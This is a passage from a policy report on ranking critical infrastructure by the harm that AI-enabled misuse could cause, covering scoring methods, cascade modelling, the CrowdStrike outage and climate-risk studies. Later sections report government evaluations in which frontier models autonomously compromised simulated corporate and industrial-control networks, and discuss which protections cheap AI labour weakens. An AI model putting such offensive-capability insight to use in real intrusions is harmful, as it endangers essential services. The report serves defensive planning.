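- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. The term is broader here than in the DHS risk formula.
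- Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more specialists or setting security standards for infrastructure.

The framework starts from kinds of attack, and its prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. But many of its indicators would matter in any emergency, so a planner could use them to adjust the estimated recovery time or harm per person. For example, a country with few spare hospital beds will lose more patients in almost any disaster.

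Gandhi and colleagues illustrated the framework with public data on Australia but did not calculate an overall score. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They could identify where the country might improve, but could not say whether it was well enough prepared because they had no definition of adequate resilience.

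Some of the trial's cyber indicators conflicted. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The trial used Australia's 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but that count would include people who write games. Any overall score would have depended heavily on how these figures were weighted. The trial is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a measure of how much harm Australia would suffer.

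### Deaths, rights and dollars

An overall score needs a common unit, and officials often use money. The Washington Military Department's *Seismic Infrastructure BCA Guidance*, which helps applicants justify earthquake protection, explains that analysts express damage, lost service, injuries and deaths in dollars so that they can compare projects with each other and each project with its cost.

FEMA's 2023 report assigns each death a value of $12.5 million, known as the value of a statistical life. The term refers to the value people place on small changes in their risk of death, not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $125 for a measure expected to prevent one death among them, they value that statistical life at $12.5 million.

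If ten people die in System A's three-day outage and nobody dies in B's, A's total rises from $240 million to $365 million and passes B's $360 million. With FEMA's previous value of $11.6 million per life, A's total would be only $356 million and B would still rank first. Part of such an increase is inflation, which would raise the other costs too, but FEMA's figures rose at different rates between the two editions, by about 8 per cent for a life and 19 per cent for a day without drinking water. An update can therefore change a close ranking even if the outages are the same.

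Idaho's points imply a price on life without stating one. With the example weights, an event that kills a thousand people gets at most 10 points for safety, the same as an event that kills one, while a five-day outage gets 15 points for duration. A team can raise the weight on safety, but the scale still wouldn't distinguish one death from a thousand.

Lost rights are even harder to value. FEMA has values for lost time, police services and hospital care, but none for a missed vote or a wrongful arrest. Omitting these harms from the score amounts to valuing them at zero, but if an analyst makes up a value, readers have nothing to check it against.

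Separate columns for money, deaths, and how many people lose a right and for how long are usually better than a single score. A system that is worst in every column ranks first, however the columns are weighted. When no system is worst in every column, someone has to make a political choice about which harms matter more, and separate columns at least make that choice visible. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2024 critique by Berman and colleagues, who object that attempts to list all of AI's social effects invite trade-offs between very different kinds of harm and let developers decide which matter. Gandhi and colleagues suggest involving affected communities in those decisions.

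Even money is not an entirely neutral measure of severity, because losing $1,000 may mean a cancelled holiday for one family and the loss of a home for another. Standard practice has been to value both losses equally, according to FEMA's *Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024). FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) describes a partial correction, which adjusts the value of preventing damage to buildings by comparing the neighbourhood's median household income with the national median. This makes the valuation fairer to poor areas but adds another weight that people can dispute.

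### Rare disasters inside an average

Average losses can understate the danger of a system whose failures are occasionally catastrophic. Suppose 99 out of 100 failures at a dam flood some fields and cost $10 million each, while the other destroys a town and costs $20 billion. The average is about $210 million. A water system whose failures always cost about $300 million would rank higher by average loss, although its worst failure is far less serious than the dam's. Analysts should show the average beside a bad case, such as the loss from the worst failure in 100.

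The worst case matters more for misuse than for accidents, because an attacker trying to do the most harm will look for the dam gate above the town. Records of past accidents could therefore make the worst outcome seem rarer than it would be in an attack. Imagining an intruder, as in Idaho National Laboratory's method, helps the team consider how bad an event could get. But a list of only worst cases would leave out the 99 dam failures that flood only fields, so planners need both a worst-case figure and one that accounts for the milder failures.

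### Changing the weights

Since there is no correct set of weights, analysts should test how much the ranking depends on the weights chosen. They can agree on several reasonable sets before seeing any results, calculate the ranking with each, and note which systems change rank. For any two systems whose order changes, they can work out the weight at which it does.

This example reuses A and B, with their area and duration scores on Idaho's scale, and adds an invented System C. C is as large as A but stays down for ten days, so it scores 5 on both criteria.

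| Weight on area | Weight on duration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

C ranks first under each weighting, so a government that can protect only one system can choose C without settling the argument about weights. If it can protect two, it also has to choose between A and B, and B ranks above A only if duration counts for more than twice as much as area.

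Idaho's guidance includes a related check for missing information, in which the team drops one criterion and recalculates the percentage. In the turbine example, the result stays at 53 or 54 per cent whether the team drops attack breadth, system integrity or cost. That is reassuring about this event's score, but a ranking can still change if other events' scores move more.

The laboratory also lets teams change the weights after scoring if the results are too similar or a criterion seems to have too little influence. This can correct a badly designed scale, but it also lets a team adjust the weights until its favourite project comes first. The laboratory asks teams to record each change and the reason for it. The Basel Committee offers a stronger safeguard by publishing the banks' indicators along with the totals and cutoffs, so outsiders can recalculate the ranking with their own weights.

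The scores need testing as well as the weights. If A's repairs took five days instead of three, its duration score would rise from 3 to 5 and it would tie with C under every set of weights in the table. Changing the weights can't reveal a missing criterion either. If B's outage were the only one that killed anyone, C would still come first in every row, because the table has no column for deaths.

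## How does damage spread from one system to another?

The estimates so far count only the harm to a system's own users. But when a town loses power, its card readers stop working and the batteries in its phone masts run down, so a shop with full shelves may have to close. To include this kind of harm, analysts need to know which systems depend on which, and how heavily.

### Cascades and common-mode failures

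Two systems may be down on the same day because one brought down the other, because something hit both, or by coincidence. *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions* (Prier, Strong and Welburn, 2023) gives an example of each. Power lines can fail in a cascade, with each failure causing the next. Houses on a flood plain flood together, although none causes another to flood. The paper calls this a common-cause failure, also known as a common-mode failure. If two drivers crash into transformers at opposite ends of a city, the whole city loses power by coincidence.

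Cascades and common-mode failures need different remedies. A battery at a phone mast can stop a power cut from causing a phone outage, but it does not help against a faulty software update that reaches every mast in the country. The phone company could limit the damage from such an update by running different software on some masts or by trying each update on a few of them first. Outside help is also harder to get in a common-mode failure. After an ordinary outage, a utility can borrow repair crews from the next region, but if the same fault has struck there too, those crews are busy.

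Some dependencies don't appear on a list of suppliers. Prier and colleagues mention internet cables laid through an existing sewer tunnel to avoid digging another. The internet company buys nothing from the sewer operator, but a collapse in the tunnel could cut off its customers. Other dependencies come from rules and budgets. Elections, for instance, depend on state and local governments to set the procedures.

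Analysts who assess one sector at a time tend to miss both kinds of failure. A phone company will examine its own masts, cables and staff, but may not examine its electricity supply. The power company will count its customers' losses, but not the card payments that fail because the phone network went down. Common-mode failures are missed because a hospital, an airline and a bank may each list the same security software as one minor purchase among hundreds, and nobody combines the lists. In *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008) describe the usual method as splitting a system into isolated parts, analysing each one and combining the results, which they consider inadequate for systems that depend on one another.

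### The inoperability model

In 2001, Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang proposed a way to calculate how failures cascade between systems, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. Their inoperability input-output model adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how a change in one industry affects the others. Inoperability is the share of planned output that a system fails to deliver, so a water company that supplies 90 per cent of its planned volume has an inoperability of 10 per cent.

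A system can lose output because something damages it directly or because another system lets it down. Suppose telecoms lose 0.6 per cent of their output for every 1 per cent that electricity loses. Their dependence on electricity is then 0.6. Adding the direct damage to the losses passed on by every other system gives:

Loss = direct damage + the sum of (dependence on each other system × that system's loss)

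For all the systems together, the equation is:

q = Aq + c

Here q lists each system's lost share of output, A is the table of dependencies and c lists the direct damage. q appears on both sides because each system's loss depends on the losses of the others. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) presents the equation alongside Leontief's, x = Ax + c, in which each industry has to produce enough to supply other industries and final customers.

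This invented example has three systems. Electricity depends on telecoms by 0.1, because grid operators need to communicate. Telecoms depend on electricity by 0.6. Payments depend on electricity by 0.3 and on telecoms by 0.5. A storm then destroys 10 per cent of electricity output and damages nothing else:

- Electricity loss = 10% + 0.1 × telecoms loss
- Telecoms loss = 0.6 × electricity loss
- Payments loss = 0.3 × electricity loss + 0.5 × telecoms loss

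Putting the second line into the first gives an electricity loss of 10% + 0.06 × electricity loss. So 94 per cent of the loss equals 10 per cent of output, and the loss is 10 ÷ 0.94, or about 10.6 per cent. Telecoms lose 0.6 times that, or about 6.4 per cent. Payments lose about 3.2 per cent through electricity and another 3.2 per cent through telecoms, for a total of about 6.4 per cent.

The extra 0.6 points in electricity come from a feedback loop. The power cut first reduces telecoms by 6 per cent, the poorer communications reduce electricity by another 0.6 points, and telecoms then lose a little more. Each round of the loop adds only 6 per cent of the previous loss (0.6 × 0.1), so the additions soon become negligible.

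The result depends heavily on where the damage starts:

| Where the 10% direct loss occurs | Electricity loses | Telecoms lose | Payments lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Telecoms | 1.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Payments | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All three at once | 11.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |

A loss that starts in payments does not spread, because neither of the other systems in this example depends on payments. An analyst who looked only at direct damage would rate the first three rows equally.

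The last row shows a common-mode failure, which the model represents as direct damage to several systems at once. Payments lose 22 per cent, more than twice their direct damage, because the failures in electricity and telecoms also cascade into them. A common-mode failure can therefore also start several cascades.

By the same arithmetic, if phone companies halved their dependence on electricity to 0.3, for instance with more batteries, telecoms would lose 3.1 per cent in the storm instead of 6.4. The loss in payments would fall from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent, even though banks had spent nothing. Jiang and Haimes (2004), in *Risk Management for Leontief-Based Interdependent Systems*, found that deliberately distributing the initial loss can also make the later losses much smaller. For example, a grid operator who has to cut a tenth of supply could keep telephone exchanges running and cut off car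 washes.

These percentages do not show which loss matters most, because 6 per cent of payments may be worth more or less than 6 per cent of telecoms. *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, by Barker and Santos, converts such losses into money. It multiplies each industry's lost share by the value of its output and adds up the results for every day of the disruption.

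### Where the dependences come from

National statistics offices publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, so analysts can fill in A for a whole economy with little effort. In Leontief's original model, a fall in demand travels from customers back to their suppliers. When a car factory closes, it buys less steel, so the steelworks produces less. The model is less suited to a power cut, where the more urgent losses travel from the supplier to its customers.

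Prier and colleagues therefore used a version that follows losses downstream, and ranked most of CISA's critical functions by how much economic activity each dollar of their output supports. Moving materials by pipeline came first, at about $1.80, followed by capital markets, radio and television broadcasting, and education. Payment services also ranked near the top, which is a reason not to take the zeros in the invented example literally. Electricity distribution ranked in the lower half.

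A power cut can do serious harm even where electricity is a small share of spending. A hospital spends far more on staff than on electricity, but it cannot run its scanners without power. Prier and colleagues acknowledge that dollar flows may miss some kinds of dependence, such as dependence on software. Their figures are also per dollar of output, so a large function with a low figure can matter more in total than a small one with a high figure. Some functions, including the operation of government, have no clear counterpart in the economic tables.

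### What the linear model leaves out

Haimes and Jiang presented the linear model as a first approximation to a more general one. In the example, the model gives an impossible loss of 106 per cent if all electricity output is destroyed. It works best for small losses, but a ranking of the worst failures mostly involves large ones.

Real losses can differ from the equation's estimates, partly because of backup supplies. The equation assumes that telecoms lose output as soon as electricity does, but a phone mast with eight hours of battery loses nothing in a six-hour power cut. Barker and Santos extended the model to include stocks of finished goods, and suggest treating backup generators in a similar way, since utilities cannot store much electricity. They also cite research that found businesses had cut their stocks by having materials arrive just when needed. This normally saves money, but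 it lets a cascade start sooner when supplies are disrupted.

Some damage also spreads only once a loss passes a threshold. Losing 1 per cent of the electricity supply may not affect telecoms at all, because the grid has some slack. Losing 90 per cent would probably stop nearly all telecoms once the backup batteries ran out, but the linear model gives a telecoms loss of only 57 per cent. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) deals with this by letting the dependence change with the size of the supplier's loss. The numbers for this are hard to find, because a country seldom loses 90 per cent of its electricity and has few records of what happens when it does.

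The basic equation also leaves out time, giving only the losses after the effects have settled. In a later version, each system moves part of the way towards the level the equation gives every day, at a speed that depends on how quickly it responds and recovers. Suppose electricity starts 10 per cent down, repairs begin at once, and each of the three systems closes half the gap each day. Payments then lose most on the third day, when they are 2.3 per cent down and electricity is only 1.5 per cent down. An official who declared the emergency over once most of the power was back would do so before the worst day for payments. Even on that day, payments lose much less than the 6.4 per cent in the basic model, because fast repairs stop the cascade from reaching its full size.

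The model also averages over places, so a national loss of 10 per cent could mean slightly less power everywhere or none in a whole region. Haimes and colleagues warn that the average can hide such concentrated losses. Distance can also protect people. They found that after hurricanes Katrina and Rita, refineries farther from the storm damage had more crude oil available. Users can also find substitutes. When a fuel pipeline in Washington State ruptured in 1999 and stayed shut for more than a year, trucks and barges carried the petrol instead, so drivers still had fuel, though at higher prices.

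Finally, inoperability measures only missing output, so the model would show no loss if a payment system credited the wrong accounts. This omission matters for AI misuse because forged instructions and corrupted records may cause damage while every machine appears to be working.

### The CrowdStrike outage

One of the best-measured common-mode failures began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for a program that watches Windows computers for intruders. Computers that installed it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

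Airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres lost computers within hours of one another because they had all bought the same CrowdStrike product, whether or not they depended on each other. The percentage of devices affected was small, but it understates the harm because CrowdStrike sold mainly to organisations, many of them large ones running services that millions of people use.

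Parametrix, which insures businesses against technology outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Health care lost about $1.9 billion, banking about $1.2 billion and airlines about $0.9 billion, though airlines lost the most per company. These figures come from a model and leave out small businesses, public bodies, other countries and any harm to patients, so the total damage to society must have been greater.

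Recovering from CrowdStrike's faulty update took much longer than withdrawing it. Many computers could not stay on long enough to receive a fix, so staff had to go to them one at a time and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of the affected software was running again by 25 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the error. For many organisations, recovery time depended on how many technicians they had and how far apart their computers were.

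Delta took longer to recover than its competitors. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million. The common-mode failure had started a cascade inside the airline, because its program for matching crews to flights could not catch up with the changes. Planes and pilots were available but in the wrong places.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how damage can spread through one shared supplier even without an attacker. An attack could be worse, because CrowdStrike knew what it had changed, withdrew the change quickly and told customers how to repair their machines. An attacker would have had no reason to withdraw the change or help customers recover.

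### RAND's climate study

The most developed assessment of a common-mode hazard that affects many more functions is about climate change. In *Assessing Risk to the National Critical Functions* (2022), Miro and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined 27 of CISA's 55 National Critical Functions. They estimated the disruption to each function by 2030, 2050 and 2100, under both current and high greenhouse gas emissions. PreventionWeb's *Assessing risk to the national critical functions* lists the eight hazards they considered: flooding, rising seas, hurricanes, severe storms, extreme cold, extreme heat, wildfire and drought.

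The ratings ran from 1, for normal operations, to 5, for critical disruption on a national scale, according to the publisher's synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's. A later RAND study, *Mitigating Risk That Climate Change Poses to the National Critical Functions* (Resetar, Lauland and colleagues, 2024), explains that a function rated 3 has trouble with routine operations over a large area but still works in most of the country.

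The functions at greatest risk were water supply and public safety (police, fire and ambulance services). Flooding, rising seas and hurricanes caused the most disruption. RAND later updated the assessment in *Assessing Risk to National Critical Functions as a Result of Climate Change*. WaterISAC's *RAND Report* (2024), a notice from a security information service for water companies, reports that water supply could face major or critical disruption by 2100.

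Electricity distribution, which delivers power from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses, had the most potential to pass its failure on to other functions. DHS's *Sector Resilience Report Electric Power Delivery* (2014) suggests why. Of the 3,352 sites assessed between 2009 and 2012, across all 16 sectors, 90 per cent needed electric power for their core operations. DHS chose which sites to assess, so the percentage may not hold for the whole economy, but few other services could come close to it. Distribution is also the last step before the customer, so a working power station cannot supply customers whose local lines are down.

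The economic ranking by Prier and colleagues put electricity distribution in the lower half, but it was based on flows of money, while Miro and colleagues looked at which functions stop when another one fails, so the two results need not conflict. For an outage caused by an attack, the approach Miro and colleagues took is usually the better guide.

Of the study's two main results, the one about electricity would transfer to AI misuse better than the one about water supply. Water supply ranks high on climate risk partly because droughts and floods affect it directly, and an attacker using AI may have quite different targets. But other systems depend on electricity in the same way whatever caused the power cut, so analysts could reuse much of the work on cascades and redo only the work on hazards.

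They would still need better data. Resetar and colleagues found that information about how and where functions depend on one another was often too thin to assess the risk to a particular place. They also concluded that reducing a function's indirect risks could work as well as reducing its direct risks, or better. In the invented example, the batteries reduced an indirect risk to payments.

### A proposal to repeat the exercise for frontier AI

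Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar study of AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They suggested that CISA or a research body such as RAND should identify which critical functions are most vulnerable to failures in the AI models they use, and which are most vulnerable to attacks by people using frontier AI. Only the second group concerns misuse of the kind this report covers, though a function could belong to both.

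The proposal changes RAND's design mainly because AI develops much faster than the climate. The first edition would cover fewer than ten functions and look only five to ten years ahead. Analysts would review it every year or two. For each function, they would assess the risk in detail, list possible protections and estimate the risk remaining with those in place. Ee and colleagues admit that even five years is hard to forecast, but think this is part of what would make the study valuable.

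Ee and colleagues would shortlist the most vulnerable functions based on existing concerns about disinformation, cybersecurity, biosecurity and the financial system. This keeps the work manageable, but like CISA's use of intelligence to choose companies, it could miss a function that nobody is worried about yet. It would be safer to screen all 55 functions quickly for the harm their failure would do, including harm passed on to other functions, and then study the worst ones in detail.

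Nobody seems to have published such a study as of October 2026, although a classified one could exist. The same month the proposal appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that told federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure sectors they oversee. But assessing each sector separately makes it hard to see cascades and shared suppliers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

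*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review written for Australia's science agency CSIRO, examines how frontier AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure. In it, Thapa and colleagues note that a compromised AI model, or compromised data or software behind it, could cause a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from the same cause. For example, several grid operators might follow the same bad advice from one company's AI assistant. A fault could also pass between systems through shared data and automated decisions, which a map of pipes and cables would not show. The review groups risks by how they arise and spread, not by function, so it does not rank water supply against payments or hospitals.

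## How far can the ranking ignore what AI can do?

Analysts can rank systems by harm without knowing what AI can do, but a government can't spend money sensibly on that basis alone. If it protected systems strictly in order of potential harm, it might start by guarding against failures that nobody is able to cause, or that nobody wants to cause. It then couldn't use that money to prevent smaller failures that happen every few years.

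In an invented example, the failure of System D would do $5 billion of damage, but the chance that someone causes it in a given year is 1 in 100,000. System E's failure would do only $200 million of damage, but the yearly chance is 1 in 50. The expected loss is therefore $50,000 a year for D and $4 million for E. A measure that halves the chance of failure would reduce the expected loss by $25,000 a year at D and $2 million at E. For the same money, the government would prevent 80 times as much expected loss by ignoring the ranking and protecting E first.

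Misuse depends on motives as well as abilities. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. For example, a better model does not give governments or criminal gangs a reason to flood a valley if they did not want to in 2020.

This is a good objection to spending by consequence alone, but it relies on knowing the likelihoods, and nobody has a long record of attacks that used the newest models. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, which could enable attacks by people who had the goal but lacked the skill. Attackers also sometimes do more damage than they intend. For example, a gang that wants a ransom from a hospital may stop its ambulances without meaning to.

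### A second stage for the ranking

A workable compromise is for analysts to rank systems by harm first and then ask, without naming any attacker, how their priorities would change if AI made certain broad kinds of work easy.

In the example, D's expected loss overtakes E's only if D's failure becomes more than 80 times as likely while the likelihood of E's stays the same. Whether AI could cause such a rise depends on why D's failure is so rare now. If D is a dam whose gates move only by hand, wider access to software skills will make little difference, but if failure is rare because only a few hundred people understand the control software, an 80-fold rise is conceivable.

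Broad assumptions about what AI can do are safer than forecasts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building its hardest simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. One did so on the first attempt. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. An owner would therefore have to repeat the second stage often, but could keep most of the first.

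*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) takes a similar view of policy in general. Because leading experts disagree so strongly about how AI will develop, it recommends making resilience the central goal instead of waiting to see who is right.

### What protects each system now

The second stage starts with whatever currently prevents the failure. This table applies it to four invented systems, listed from most to least harmful.

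| System | Main protection | If skilled computer work becomes cheap | If convincing impersonation becomes cheap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Staff have to move the gates by hand | Holds | Holds |
| Regional water supply | Few people understand the control software | Weakens | Weakens |
| Large bank transfers | A clerk approves unusual requests | Mostly holds | Weakens |
| Mobile phone network | A second network uses different equipment | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |

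Water supply is the first candidate for spending on protection from AI misuse under both assumptions, although the dam's failure would do more harm. The dam's owner may still have good reason to strengthen it against floods. Bank transfers join water supply only under the second assumption. Nobody seems to have compared these four kinds of protection by testing them, so the entries are based mostly on reasoning.

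The scarcity of expertise looks like the protection most exposed to AI, since a model can supply on demand skills that take a person years to learn. Cheap AI labour also removes a protection that owners rarely list, being too small to be worth attacking. A water company with 3,000 customers is an unattractive target if an attack takes a specialist two weeks, but an attacker can try hundreds of such companies if each attempt costs $200 and runs unattended.

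A model cannot turn a valve, so physical barriers should last longer. It could tell someone how to do it, but that person would still have to get past the fence and risk arrest. However, the owner might remove the barrier without realizing it, for instance by fitting a remote control so that staff don't have to drive out at night.

Redundancy still protects a system if the backup does not share software with the main one. Even then it protects less, because an attacker with plenty of cheap labour can work on both at once.

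Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research, while attacks on people, such as fraud with faked voices, were already happening on a large scale. They cite studies reporting rises of 135 per cent in social engineering, which means deceiving people into granting access or money, and 260 per cent in voice phishing since the adoption of ChatGPT. The timing does not prove that AI caused these rises. But recognising a manager's voice is now a weak way for a clerk to check a request. Ringing the manager back on a number already on file is better, because it works however good the imitation is.

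### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The clearest evidence about expertise comes from AISI's cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which the institute gives a model a goal, such as taking control of the network, and records how far it gets without human help.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company. It has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

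The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, since three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

These networks were easy targets because AISI had already given the model access to them, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore built harder ranges, and in December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power station as the name might suggest. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

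GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The Zero Energy result falls short of a break-in at a real, well-run company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start with more internal access than AISI intended, though without login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive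 Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

Some test conditions held the models back, and AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not measure what the models could do with a skilled person steering them, and it expects larger budgets and better supporting software to improve the results.

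Safeguards on the leading models may also help for only a limited time. The Decoder reports that two freely downloadable models performed as well on 70 shorter cyber tasks as closed models had four to five months earlier, although they lagged further behind on the ranges. AISI cautions that future downloadable models may take longer to repeat the most recent jumps.

Novices can already benefit from models on public sale. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested exercises that RAND had earlier given to people. With eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, participants did not do significantly better than without AI, and they almost never solved the harder exercises. By April 2026 an AI agent could solve each one in under an hour, and the whole set for less than $20, with prompts that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity.

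The exercises used deliberately vulnerable systems with no defenders, so they are better evidence of what skill costs an attacker than of how likely an attack is to succeed. However, reports from real incidents support the same conclusion. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks but gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

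In one of the suspected cases, an attack in November disrupted some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. Benefit and pension payments continued as normal. An assessment that starts from the system's function would therefore rate this attack much lower than one that stopped payments, whatever tools the attackers used.

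### Industrial controls

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. AISI has one cyber range for operational technology, called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished the test in three of ten attempts, which shows that models have at least some ability to handle industrial systems. We can't infer from this how often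 they would succeed at a real plant, where staff may notice that a tank is filling at the wrong time and a mechanical valve may release the pressure regardless of what the computer does.

The need to understand the physical process has been an important barrier to attackers. An intruder who can switch off a pump may still not know whether that will empty a town's pipes or just start the spare. Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, was exceptional partly because its makers knew so much about the machines and their controls. Because this knowledge matters, the Idaho method includes a phase for working out what an attacker would need to know.

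AI probably weakens this barrier without removing it. A model can explain in general how a water treatment plant works, and can read manuals much faster than a person. But it can't look up facts nobody has written down, such as that operators avoid a certain pump because it overheats. Site documents fall between these two kinds of knowledge, so keeping them secure becomes more important as models get better at using them. No published test seems to separate these kinds of knowledge, and Cooling Tower alone cannot show how much each one matters.

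Operational technology is also slow to repair. A waterworks, for example, has to keep running while engineers change its controls. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation as one constraint, along with few opportunities for testing, old equipment joined to newer networks, and processes in which a delay can be dangerous. A security executive told ITPro in *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* that some older systems cannot take security updates or run modern protections at all. Owners may have to replace such systems.

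If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and its engineers are equally likely to discover a flaw at any time, they will wait six months on average to fix it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months in November 2025. At the faster rate, task length would grow about 2.4-fold in those six months. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more damage, but by the time of the repair, the model the owner had planned for would be two or three releases out of date.

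The NCSC advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours and to take systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively. For a waterworks, that may mean disconnecting a controller from the network and sending someone to operate the controller on site. The water keeps flowing, but the plant needs more staff and adjustments take longer.

### Laboratory biology

In biology, by contrast, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome.

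The trial is better evidence about human misuse than a model's score on a written biology exam, because participants had to do the work by hand. It gives some support to treating practical skill as a separate protection from expertise, since a model that can explain a procedure still can't feel problems such as a leaking tube.

The null result from mid-2025 does not prove that AI gave no help, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The trial also did not cover experienced scientists or newer models. RAND's cyber study had also found no significant benefit from 2025 chatbots, and within a year agents could do the same exercises almost alone. But those agents could take over the entire task because it was on a computer, whereas in a laboratory someone or something still has to handle the cells. A planner could reasonably assume that cyber skills are easy to obtain now and test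 separately what would happen if practical laboratory skills became easy to obtain, without treating the null result as a permanent limit.

### When the infrastructure itself runs on AI

The test so far treats AI as outside the system. *Load-Bearing*, a December study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes how US infrastructure is coming to rely on AI in its own operations. AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Its data centres in turn depend on electricity, water and telecommunications.

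The inoperability model from the previous section can show how much dependence on AI adds to a loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that electricity loses 0.2 per cent of its output for every 1 per cent that AI services lose, and AI services lose 0.9 per cent for every 1 per cent that electricity loses. A storm that destroys 10 per cent of electricity output then causes a total electricity loss of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or about 12.2 per cent. If grid staff can still do most of the work without AI, so that electricity loses only 0.05 per cent for every 1 per cent that AI services lose, the total is about 10.5 per cent. This difference is why it matters to keep the ability to run the grid without AI.

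Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a decision. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, the utilities restored it within hours, partly by sending staff to operate equipment by hand. A utility that no longer employs staff who can do this has lost a protection, even if its software has improved.

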